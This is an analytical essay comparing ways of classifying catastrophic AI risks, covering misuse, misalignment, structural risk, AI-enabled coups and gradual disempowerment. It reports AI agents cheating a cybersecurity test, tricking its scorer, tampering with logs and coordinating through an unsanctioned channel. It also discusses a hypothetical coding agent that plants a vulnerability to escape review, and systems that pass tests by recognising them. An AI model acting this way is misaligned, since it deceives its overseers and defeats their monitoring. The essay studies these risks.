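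Shah's reply is the most damaging to Krueger's case, since it suggests that Krueger's proposed solution could have the same side effect as the problem it is meant to fix. Krueger called it a good point and conceded a rhetorical argument against talking about structure, but still thought structure described reality better. Krueger also worried that the word "accident" leads people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

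Another participant in the discussion of Krueger's post noted that people in road safety are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that President Carter's commission on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Someone else objected that the word sounds minor, since people use it for breaking a plate. The participants had no better evidence than these examples, which show that usage varies between fields. Byrnes eventually accepted that some readers hear the word as Krueger does, and promised to clarify it where it might matter.

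### The quarrel over causes

Byrnes also asked whether Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced every "accident" with "incident that was not specifically intended and desired by the people who pressed 'run'" on the AI's code. The answer would show whether Krueger's objection went beyond the word itself.

Krueger would object to the longer phrase because it still assumes one body of code and one group of people who run it, which excludes many possible disasters. In the loss of work and influence, for example, thousands of organisations run thousands of systems, and no single system is responsible. A scheme that sorts threats by the responsible system can't classify such cases, however it defines "accident".

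Byrnes still wanted to distinguish outcomes that developers wanted from those they did not. In Byrnes's experience, newcomers who hear a warning about AI killing everybody tend to assume that someone would use it to do so on purpose, even after repeated explanations. Rob Bensinger thought the distinction becomes clearer when the discussion includes disasters short of extinction. Someone who used AI to build a global totalitarian state would have intended that outcome. But if a would-be dictator lost control of the AI, Bensinger would call the result an accident, because the dictator's wishes would no longer affect what happened.

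Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that the developers had to seek the outcome or only that they could predict it. Krueger does not count a known side effect as an accident. Seb Farquhar, another participant, read Krueger as saying that much of the danger, perhaps most, lies between accident and misuse, in events that people cause through negligence.

Byrnes and Bensinger disagree with Krueger mainly about how to classify a disaster that people foresaw but did not want. Byrnes and Bensinger group it with accidents, because the AI system is out of control either way and engineers need to know how to prevent that. Krueger wants to know why the people involved went ahead. Both questions are legitimate, because preventing an unsafe release requires better tests for the engineers and a reason for managers to wait for the results.

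Byrnes and Krueger also disagreed about remedies. Byrnes wanted researchers to work towards a technical manual for building artificial general intelligence without losing control of it. Krueger thought this incredibly ambitious, and argued that people would find it easier to coordinate on never building such a system than on building one only once it was safe. Byrnes doubted that anyone could postpone building one forever, and if nobody could, someone would eventually need the manual.

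Byrnes and Krueger largely agreed that "accident" and "misuse" make a poor dichotomy for existential risk. Byrnes imagined a war in which each side's AI tries to win, as its generals want, and all the humans die in the crossfire. Byrnes would call this neither an accident nor misuse. They still differed in emphasis. Byrnes regarded cases in which the designers' intentions are unclear as exceptions that can usually be set aside, while Krueger doubted that the line between intended and unintended was as clear as it looked.

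Krueger is right that the two groups fail as a complete scheme, and the war is enough to show it. The stronger claim, that the distinction is hardly ever useful, does not follow. A commenter called zeshen compared deaths from guns. An actor who mistakes a real gun for a prop, a school shooting and a war all call for different measures, even though each has deeper causes. Krueger allowed that the distinction might help in very limited contexts. Choosing safeguards is one of them, and it is hardly a minor one. (Richard Ngo attacks a neighbouring line, between misuse and misalignment, on other grounds.)

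### A class of risks or a way of looking

Krueger recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* as a primer. It draws on the 2019 article and a talk by Zwetsloot. Clarke and Whittlestone had noticed people using "structural risk" to mean different things, and they separate two meanings.

In the first and more basic sense, structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, by asking which incentives make people, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do something harmful. For instance, even if terrorists commit the bioweapon attack, one can still ask whether researchers released the model because publishing it would help their reputations. In this sense, a risk can have structural causes and still be misuse.

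On this reading, it also makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can only ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Krueger's claim that the large majority of existential risk is structural then makes sense only if it means that incentives contribute heavily to most routes to disaster, in which case it no longer divides those routes into groups.

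In the second sense, structural risks fall into two classes, which match the two directions of influence in the 2019 article. The first class is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. It also includes part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which competent people without bad intentions gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind. The second class is "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, such as a nuclear war that becomes more likely because AI has exposed one side's missiles. A team that lists only harms done by AI systems would miss the second class.

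Clarke and Whittlestone allow threats in either class to count as accidents or misuse too. They describe the Uber crash as an accident as well, because the engineers showed some incompetence. Similarly, when language models spread and people use them for mass misinformation, the threat is both structural and a case of misuse. Only some cases, including Christiano's, can happen without malice or incompetence.

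Krueger welcomed the two classes and hoped that others would adopt them, but objected to calling the Uber crash an accident when the engineers had probably realised that they were making the car less safe. Clarke replied that the post had never called the crash simply an accident, but had also come to think that the whole division mostly introduces a confusing abstraction. Things may go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of them. One could call a risk structural if it is "mostly" about incentives, but nobody has said what "mostly" means.

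Clarke's doubt is strongest when structure is used to label a single event. Incompetence and incentives both contributed to the Uber crash, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. The doubt is weaker for the war and the loss of work. Without a third group, the scheme omits those scenarios, as happened before 2019, and a team using it may never discuss them.

Another comment on the post suggests borrowing a finer scale from law, running from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about) to accident (something the person could not have been expected to foresee). This scale captures what Krueger thought the dichotomy hid. The company behind the unsafe release was reckless, and would have been only negligent if it had never thought to check its tests. However,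 the scale is based on what one person knew and wanted. It helps little with the loss of work and influence, where an employer can foresee exactly what replacing its own staff will do but cannot control what all the other employers decide.

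## The first axis: human intent or AI goals

The source-of-threat axis runs from harms that humans intend to harms that come from an AI system's own goals. Under the catalogue writer's rule, if a creator or user wanted an outcome and used AI to get it, the source is human, however much of the work the AI did. A terrorist who has an agent design a pathogen is therefore at one end of the axis, and an agent that deceives its developers to seize power is at the other.

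The writer expected human and AI goals to need different defences. Human goals are at least familiar. Shah and colleagues observe that people who already misuse generative AI often do so for money or reputation, and that societies have long had institutions for dealing with such people. Police can stop an attack before it happens, and the threat of prison deters most people from trying.

An AI system's goals come from its training and can be much stranger than any human criminal's. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes code and earns a reward for each change that goes into use. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. Once its developers trust it with more permissions, it plants a vulnerability that lets it release code without review.

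In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how they did it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat throughout a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The agents did all this to score well on a test, whereas human hackers usually want money or secrets.

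### Two questions on one axis

The writer's rule depends on who acted and whether that actor wanted the harm, but it gives only one answer. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) records them separately. Its database holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. Where the description allows, it codes each risk by entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before or after deployment).

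Slattery and colleagues started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which had a single list of causes: on purpose, by mistake, the environment, and the AI system acting independently. The first two items describe an intention and the last describes an actor. Over three rounds of trying the scheme on real entries and revising it, they split the list in two.

Crossing actor with intention gives four combinations.

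| | Harm intended | Harm not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A hacker uses an AI system to attack a power station | Uber's engineers switch off a car's emergency brake, and the car kills a pedestrian |
| AI | A coding agent plants a vulnerability so that it can escape review | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |

Only the cases in the "harm intended" column fit clearly on the source-of-threat axis. The Uber crash had no human source under the writer's rule, because nobody wanted it, and no AI source, because the car was not pursuing a goal of its own. The overloaded line, which Shah and colleagues use as an example of a mistake, also has neither source.

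Putting both cases in the middle of the axis would make the chart ambiguous. The fraudster whose agent chooses its own methods already belongs there, because the human's aim and the system's choices both contribute to the harm. Readers couldn't tell whether a threat at the midpoint had both sources or neither, and the responses would be quite different.

Separating the questions makes negligence hard to classify. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. If a manager launches a medical chatbot expecting its bad advice to kill a few patients, this definition groups the deaths with deliberate poisonings. If the manager never thought about the danger, it groups them with honest mistakes. The writer's rule depends on what people wanted, so it would not count either launch as having a human source.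 The four-way table is therefore also open to the complaint in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that neither word fits people who see a danger and go ahead anyway.

It is also easy to separate the questions on paper and then merge them again when filling in the answers. *Astra* (2026), another taxonomy of AI risks, has one field for the responsible party and another for intent. It tells users to hold the AI system responsible when a failure is intrinsic to the design, and the end user responsible when someone intentionally does harm. If a health chatbot gives false advice because its developers chose poor data, the record will name the chatbot, and the developers will disappear from it. (Even with clearer definitions, Slattery and colleagues could not assign about a fifth of the risks they coded to either a human or an AI.)

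A taxonomy also has to specify whose intentions count. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent. That works for a company worried about its customers and its models, but it leaves out harm that the company itself intends. If the head of an AI laboratory builds a system to help overthrow the government, the system is doing what its developer wants, so neither definition applies. The writer's rule handles this case better because it covers creators as well as users.

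### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo suggested, as a provocation, dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. The suggestion came in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk from October 2024 that drew on research done at OpenAI. Ngo noted that the other speakers disagreed about whether there were three types of AI risk or four, but all included misuse and misalignment.

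The argument starts from the difference between tools and agents. Someone who misuses a tool still has to carry out the harmful act, but someone who misuses an agent mostly just gives it an instruction. The agent may then behave just like a misaligned agent that came up with the plan itself. The two cases differ only in where the plan came from, and Ngo doubts that this is the best basis for dividing up threats.

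Ngo also finds that the technical work overlaps. Developers can use much of the same machinery to monitor an AI for misalignment and to monitor its users for misuse. An AI that behaves well until it suddenly misbehaves is hard to detect for much the same reasons as one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted. Secret messages between AIs resemble jailbreaks, which are requests that a user words to get round a model's safety training, because both are inputs that lead an AI to do something bad.

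For governance, Ngo thinks the actors involved matter more. Ngo suspects that most of the worst bioweapons come from militaries, although people usually discuss them as something terrorists might build with an openly released model. The risk from terrorists is a reason not to release the model. But a state that builds its own models will have them whether or not anyone else releases one, and open models might then help the defenders. Misalignment also varies with the actors involved. A misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one deployed throughout a major military.

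Ngo proposes thinking instead about a "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AIs that is trying to grab power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. Either the humans or the AIs might be in charge, and it's possible that nobody knows which. Ngo believes people working on defences can usually ignore this question.

### How agents have behaved since

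Ngo was right about where misuse was heading. In November 2025 Anthropic reported disrupting what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* cites that report as one source for a scenario in which an AI takes power for itself. A case of spying can be evidence for a takeover scenario because both involve many of the same capabilities.

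The Hugging Face incident also supports Ngo's argument. No human ordered the break-in, but the company's security team still had to find and fix the vulnerabilities, much as they would have after an attack by a criminal gang.

However, how a harm begins matters more than Ngo allows. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that alignment training will often lead an agent to refuse when its principal (the person it acts for) has malicious intent. That chance to stop the harm is missing when an agent forms a harmful plan by itself, because there is no request to refuse. The same paper describes a shopping agent that exceeds its implied authority because it does not understand the consequences. Its later actions might look like fraud, but finding out how they began would show that nobody had planned to commit fraud.

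Refusals are an unreliable safeguard. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) note in *Misalignment or misuse?* that users commonly find ways around them, and that agents currently give attackers more openings than plain language models do. These weaknesses give developers something specific to improve.

The technical defences against misuse and misalignment partly overlap. Shah and colleagues rely on monitoring against both, but testing differs between them. To test safeguards against misuse, a company's staff can play the attacker. Shah and colleagues would give them extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. If the staff still can't get dangerous help from the model, that is decent evidence that outsiders can't either. A misaligned system, however, might pass its tests because it recognises them as tests. Training it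 on whatever the monitors catch could also backfire by teaching it to hide the behaviour rather than stop.

Shah and colleagues add that monitoring cannot replace alignment when AI systems help to build their successors. A monitor may prevent obvious harm, but it cannot ensure that a system does its best work on research that humans struggle to check. Misuse has no close equivalent of this problem.

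Even the usefulness of AI monitors depends on the goals AIs have. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that today's misalignment is "bounded", because a model's failures stay related to its task. A model may follow the letter of an instruction and miss the point, or, to finish the task, break rules any user would expect it to keep. It generally doesn't pretend to do the task while working towards an unrelated goal. If Barak is right, developers can have one AI monitor another, since two models with different instructions won't conspire to pursue a plan of their own.

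Barak published the essay on July 13, 2026, the last day of the period that OpenAI treats as the Hugging Face incident. The agents' motive fits the description well, since they were after a score on their task, but their teamwork fits it less well. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unsanctioned channel. These agents shared a test, so the incident doesn't show that a monitor with different instructions would have joined in, but it makes the assumption look less safe.

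Bounded misalignment would also mean that few of today's failures belong at the far AI end of the axis. The agents' aims were a distorted version of what humans had asked for, and an axis can place such a case partway along. On this point, Ngo's criticism therefore applies more strongly to the two categories "misuse" and "misalignment", which allow no middle position, than to the axis.

Ngo's bioweapons example shows that "misuse" covers too much, but not that misuse and misalignment belong together. A taxonomy can record the kind of actor and the source of the threat as separate properties, as the catalogue's writer later did.

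### Is the coalition a better unit?

Coups are the best example in support of Ngo's proposal. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out two threat models side by side. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power. The AI in the first is misaligned and power-seeking and takes power for itself, while the AI in the second takes power for the small group that controls it.

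The defences overlap as well. *AI-enabled coups* recommends monitoring AI systems for suspicious behaviour, making their capabilities public, and improving security so that insiders cannot tamper with training. It also recommends audits for secret loyalties. An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the law and the public while it covertly works for one person, perhaps the chief executive who had it trained that way. An auditor who discovered a hidden agenda might not know at first whether a person had planted it or it had emerged by accident in training, but it would be unsafe to put the system in charge of an army in either case.

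But Ngo defines a coalition as trying to grab power. This excludes a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible and has no interest in ruling the survivors. It also excludes agents trying to get a better test score, and the agent that overloads a power line. "Misaligned coalition" is therefore a good name for the large group of threats in which humans and AIs seek power together, but it can't replace misuse and misalignment in a taxonomy that is supposed to be exhaustive.

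Deterrence also depends on whether a human or an AI is in charge. The threat of prison can deter a general or a chief executive, but courts have no comparable threat to use against an AI agent. Arresting a human who leads a coalition with an AI may end the plot, but if the AI leads, it may be able to replace the person arrested.

The source of a threat also affects research priorities. *Alignment is not all you need* suggests that malfunctions will largely resolve themselves as AI systems become more competent, and that existing measures, such as those that stop bioterrorists today, can deal with most threats of misuse. This view may be too optimistic about misuse, given how easily users get past refusals. Misalignment is the one problem of the three that people have worked on for years without being sure how to solve. That difference is still a reason to keep the problems separate, because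 a budget for "coalitions" would not show how much money went to misalignment.

### When alignment helps the wrong person

Ngo's analogies leave out a conflict between the two problems. The standard remedy for misalignment is to make an AI system do what its operator wants, which is also what an operator with terrible aims would like. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this conflict for AI that far exceeds human abilities. If such a system has goals its designers did not intend, it may disempower humanity. But nobody could use it to set up a dictatorship, because a plan with many steps needs a system that reliably follows it, and solving alignment would provide one.

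Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that this follows from the meaning of "alignment". They argue that it depends on whose goals the AI shares. A system aligned only with its owner gives no weight to anyone else, so the owner can use it against other people. A system aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would take all of them into account, but anyone who gains enough access can retrain it to serve a smaller group.

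They find the same problem in developers' methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers typically aim for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful and honest model is more useful to a poisoner than an unreliable one. Training for harmlessness works against this, but a small amount of further training can remove it, which makes openly released models the easiest to abuse. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, can make the model more or less honest, depending on who uses the technique. The developers of constitutional AI, a method that replaces most human feedback with feedback from another model, acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train.

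Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares the goals its operator has now, while a dynamically aligned one adopts new goals as the operator's change. Suppose a dictator first wants to win an election and later decides to abolish elections. A statically aligned system might then stop cooperating, while a dynamically aligned one would help with both. Static alignment limits long campaigns of misuse, but ordinary users change their minds too, so the system could become misaligned with them over time.

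A highly capable agent might instead have the goal of resisting misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect such an agent would usually succeed, if its training had really instilled the goal. But many safety researchers also want AI systems to accept outside correction, and a system that accepts any correction will also accept it from someone with no right to give it.

Barak thinks that relying on an AI's good character to prevent power grabs will fail. An AI model in a classified facility sees very little beyond its task and may not realise that the task is part of a coup, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour. Armed forces will also want systems that behave predictably and seldom refuse. Nor does Barak want an AI that leaks state secrets whenever it believes that is right. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues for giving courts, legislators,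 journalists and citizens their own strong AI to scrutinise the government. Because officials can erase an AI monitor's memory, they could show it more classified material than they would show any human.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung looked at only a few techniques and describe their conclusion as speculative. It is not an argument for leaving AI misaligned. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs, does not enable misuse in the same direct way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also expect many social measures to reduce the dangers of both misalignment and misuse, including outside risk assessments, clearer liability and less competition to be first.

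The conflict does show that the axis is useful for asking, about any threat, what would happen if the AI did exactly what its user wanted. The coding agent would stop causing harm, so aligning it with its user would help. The attack on the power station would still go ahead, probably more efficiently. Nothing would change for the overloaded line, because the agent was already trying to do what its operators wanted but lacked a fact about the line.

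### A dictator whose AI has other plans

Suppose a general wants to rule a country and has sole access to an advanced AI system. The general orders it to plan a coup and to make the army's drones secretly loyal. But during training, the AI acquired its own goal of controlling as much computing power as it can, and a coup would help with that. The drones surround parliament, and the general becomes head of state. For two years the general signs decrees that the AI drafts, until the AI stops taking orders.

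Under the writer's rule, the coup has a human source, because the general intended it and used AI to achieve it. The general never intended the loss of control two years later, so its source is the AI's goal. The period between the two is harder to classify. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant asks how to classify a takeover in which a human leader believes he or she is in charge, but the AIs are using the leader for convenience and are almost certain to win eventually. The participant regards this as partly a matter of definition. A taxonomy doesn't have to settle the question if it records the coup and the loss of control as two linked events, each with its own source.

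The link matters because the general's ambition makes it easier for the AI to take over. One participant in the same discussion argues that coup leaders have to trust their AI, since most humans oppose the plan and so cannot help keep the AI in check. If the AI then hands over power, this is some evidence that it was aligned. But another participant replies that a misaligned AI might still find humans useful for a while. During those two years, even the general could not be sure whether the AI was aligned.

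Ngo is right that a good audit before the coup might have exposed the drones' secret loyalty, the AI's own goal or both, and would have been worth doing whoever was in charge. But the general had a reason to hesitate, because an AI that might betray its user is a poor tool for seizing power. Making the AI more obedient would have removed that reason and left the country under a dictator with a dependable army.

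## The second axis: concentrated or diffuse agency

The second axis runs from harms that one actor drives, such as a terrorist attack or an AI takeover, to harms that nobody in particular drives, such as gradual disempowerment.

The catalogue writer defined the axis by two properties: how much agency a threat involves and how concentrated that agency is. People often add a third without saying so.

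### Three properties under one name

"Concentrated agency" can refer to any of the following:

- how much goal-directed action goes into causing the harm
- how many actors share in causing it
- how concentrated power is in the world afterwards

In an AI takeover, all three occur together, because one system works hard towards its goal, acts alone and ends up with all the power. But many separate decisions can also concentrate power. Suppose ten thousand employers replace their staff with AI over twenty years. None of them wants to change the government, and none is big enough to do so. As wages disappear, so does income tax, and the government comes to rely on a levy on three AI companies. It no longer needs its citizens' money or labour. Parliament still meets, but the president has no reason to listen to it, and the result is close to a dictatorship.

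The reverse can happen too. If a cult releases an engineered virus and the state collapses, hundreds of towns and militias may end up running themselves.

| Scenario | Action aimed at the harm | Actors causing it | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system takes over | A great deal | One | With the AI |
| Employers replace their staff | None | Thousands | Mostly with the president |
| A cult releases a virus | A great deal | One group | Scattered |
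| One company's faulty update blacks out a power grid | None | One company | Unchanged |

Of the three measures, the number of actors is the most useful for sorting causes, because planners can use it to judge how many people a safeguard has to reach. The amount of action aimed at the harm overlaps with the first axis, which already covers whether anybody wanted the harm. Who holds power afterwards is a consequence rather than a cause, so a taxonomy can record it separately.

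The words "unipolar" and "multipolar" usually describe how power is distributed. A scenario is unipolar if one actor dominates and multipolar if several powerful actors interact, but the threshold for dominance varies. Bales sets it very high, counting a world as unipolar only if one actor could safely ignore the united opposition of everybody else. By that standard, human civilisation has always been multipolar, even after the Cold War, because other nations and corporations could still check the power of the United States.

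The distribution of power is also easy to leave out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence), and acknowledges that the rating doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. A country whose president decides everything might therefore score as high as one whose citizens all have a say.

We also need a rule for counting actors, since an army could count as one actor or a million. In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, suggested counting AI systems as a single actor if they all pursue the same goal. Under this rule, rival laboratories' systems would normally count separately. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned channel in July 2026 would probably count as one actor, at least while they were all trying to pass the same test.

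### The one-actor test

In discussing structure, Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that changing one person's behaviour often leaves the risk about the same. This suggests testing how concentrated a threat is by how much of the risk would go away if one actor changed course, which doesn't depend on counting actors.

Suppose there are five AI developers, and each independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41%. If one developer shuts down, that chance falls to about 34%.

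Even that small improvement may not last. The closed company's customers and engineers will go to its rivals, which may then grow faster and take more chances. If each rival's risk rises from 10% to about 12.3%, the total risk returns to 41%. If instead only one developer could cause the catastrophe, and had a 41% chance of doing so, shutting it down would eliminate the risk.

The developers may also fail together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that the failures of connected AI systems may become correlated. In the extreme case, all five developers rely on one flawed method, so either all of them cause a catastrophe or none does. The total risk is then only 10%, but closing one company would not reduce it.

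| Invented case | Risk at first | Risk after one developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent developers, rivals do not react | 41% | 34% |
| Five independent developers, rivals take up the share | 41% | 41% |
| Five developers with one shared flaw | 10% | 10% |
| One developer | 41% | 0% |

A regulator could deal with the single developer through one order, but the five need a rule that binds them all. No legitimate authority exists to impose such a rule on states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence policymaker Bob Work, who thought the United States would accept autonomous weapons only if its adversaries accepted them first and gained an advantage from their speed. On this view, American restraint would depend on what those adversaries decided.

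*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* links this way of thinking to Andrew Critch's idea of a "robust agent-agnostic process", which continues in much the same way whichever agents take part. The employers who replace their staff with AI are an example, because if one refuses, another uses the AI and takes the business.

The one-actor test measures how replaceable an actor is, not how many actors there are. Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment in which two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one version on American driving rules, which required pulling over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which required pulling over to the left. Untrained versions failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. Retraining either one would have solved the problem. The one-actor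 test therefore gives the same result here as for a lone terrorist, even though both drivers contributed to the failures and neither was at fault.

The answer also depends on the time frame. Shutting down a lone developer removes the risk this year, but somebody else may build the same system in five years. Anyone who reports a result from the test should say which change they imagined and how long they expect it to last.

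### A map with four corners

The AI Safety Camp team used concentration as one side of a map of paths to uncontrollable AI. The horizontal axis shows how far one actor dominates, and the vertical axis shows how much control AI systems have compared with humans. That gives four corners:

- **Bottom left:** humans are in control and nobody dominates. The team put the world of 2023 here.
- **Top left:** many AI systems gradually take control, and society may break down as it does in Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
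- **Bottom right:** a company or state uses AI to rule the world and fixes its own values in place, perhaps as a permanent dictatorship.
- **Top right:** a single misaligned AI dominates the future.

The team considered the first three corners unstable and expected the world to drift from any of them to the top right. The team's strongest version of this claim is that all AI systems will eventually converge on one goal.

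The argument starts from the premise that if rivals have AI systems that improve themselves at different speeds, the fastest will soon outgrow the others. Human rivals often cooperate because each has skills that the other lacks, and neither can become much more intelligent. An AI without that limit could learn any skill itself and would gain nothing from a weaker partner. If a company or state got ahead, its leaders would rely on their AI more and more until they were figureheads. The team also cites prehistory, when *Homo sapiens* wiped out the other human species.

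The prehistoric example is weaker than it looks. Under the team's own rule, actors with different goals count separately, so humanity has never been a single actor. A cleverer species displaced its rivals and then divided into thousands of tribes, states and companies, which is a multipolar outcome. (That was no comfort to the Neanderthals. Many AI systems could push humans aside in the same way without ever merging into one.)

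Whether the leader pulls away also depends on how quickly its discoveries spread. Suppose AI compresses a hundred years of progress into one. If the leader's research alone speeds up, a one-year lead will be worth as much as a hundred-year lead is today, and nobody will catch up. But if copying, spying and hiring speed up just as much, gaining a one-year lead will be as hard as gaining a hundred-year lead is now. The most likely case is somewhere in between, because the spread of ideas still depends partly on people.

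Economists would argue that a stronger party can gain from trading with a weaker one. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because each hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. However, this protects the secretary only if the surgeon would rather trade than steal, and it does not guarantee a wage anyone could live on.

A leader might also use force before its rivals could catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the first developer of superintelligence could use threats or war to stop all other AI programmes and make its dominance permanent. It adds that such a state might not remain stable internally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a decisive advantage could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy, but adds that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states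 to adapt.

The drift to one AI therefore depends on whether the leader's advantages grow faster than they spread to rivals, and on whether the leader is willing and able to attack. The team may be right about both, but it assumes this more than it argues for it. Its claim that every AI will end up with the same goal is even harder to defend, because one system can dominate others without changing their goals. A taxonomy should include threats in a multipolar world even if that world proves temporary, because, as Bales points out, it may still be important to get through a short multipolar period well.

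### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a diffuse threat. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' dependence on people to run them is a less visible but more important reason. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies have to please people with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

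If AI becomes a better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles, the dependence ends. An employer who keeps human staff loses business to one who does not. As people earn less and governments need them less, their votes and strikes have less influence. Societal systems may then gradually stop serving what people want, even if each AI does exactly what its operator specified.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to oil states, where a government funded by oil revenue has less reason to listen to its citizens. The comparison supports the part of the argument that links tax to accountability. It offers less support for the parts about the economy and culture, where there is no precedent for a society that can do without human labour.

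Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy government could correct an unhealthy economy, for two reasons. First, the companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, so the damage spreads beyond the economy. Second, repairs can move the weakness somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to eat, but they now rely on the state for that income, and the state no longer depends on them.

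*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two degrees of loss. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but nearly all economic activity serves purposes other than theirs. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Power might pass to AI systems that nobody understands or to a totalitarian state, so a classification based on where power ends up would have to list gradual disempowerment in two places.

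The threat looks thoroughly diffuse under the one-actor test. A company that refuses to automate may go bankrupt. A country that refuses may protect its own citizens for a while, but the most powerful economies could then be the ones whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AI may decide or own, taxes on AI revenue, and stronger democratic processes. They expect many of these measures to need international coordination, and they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

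The loss may begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Such a team might express values that its human members would not have expressed without the AI, and still win because it is more efficient. Important work could then drift from human values while people still had jobs, and the drift would not show up in employment figures.

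### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a distinction that looks similar. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

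Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, small private laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. For example, a public that no longer trusts any source of information will respond badly to a blackout or an epidemic.

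Much of this harm comes from concentrated actors. The people who hijack devices and design pathogens act deliberately, and arresting one group would prevent that group's attacks. But no attacker planned how the harms combine, so that part is diffuse. A chart would need one point for each attack and another for the resulting collapse.

The scenario also ends differently from gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh expects a triggering event and a collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that could continue through decades of economic growth without any obvious disaster.

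Decisive and accumulative risks differ mainly in how the harm develops over time, so they do not match the two ends of the concentration axis. One ruling party could spend twenty years building a surveillance state, a gradual but concentrated harm. The flash crash of 2010 was sudden and at least partly diffuse, because automated trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down within minutes.

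Kasirzadeh quotes a passage by the philosopher Toby Ord that brings the two ideas close together. Ord contrasts nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, with climate change, which results from the small effects of everyone's choices. But Kasirzadeh also uses the steady build-up of nuclear arsenals as an example of accumulating risk. Nuclear weapons can therefore illustrate either a sudden or a gradual danger, though few governments control them in either case.

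### The missing opposition

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out resistance. In Jedlička's reading, both include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and people who lose their jobs or privacy do not organise, change governments or restrict the technology, at least not effectively. Jedlička regards this as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

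People also react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could likewise set off mass movements and conflict before the technology arrives, and calls such a break a "social singularity". The future might then branch or reverse instead of moving smoothly in one direction.

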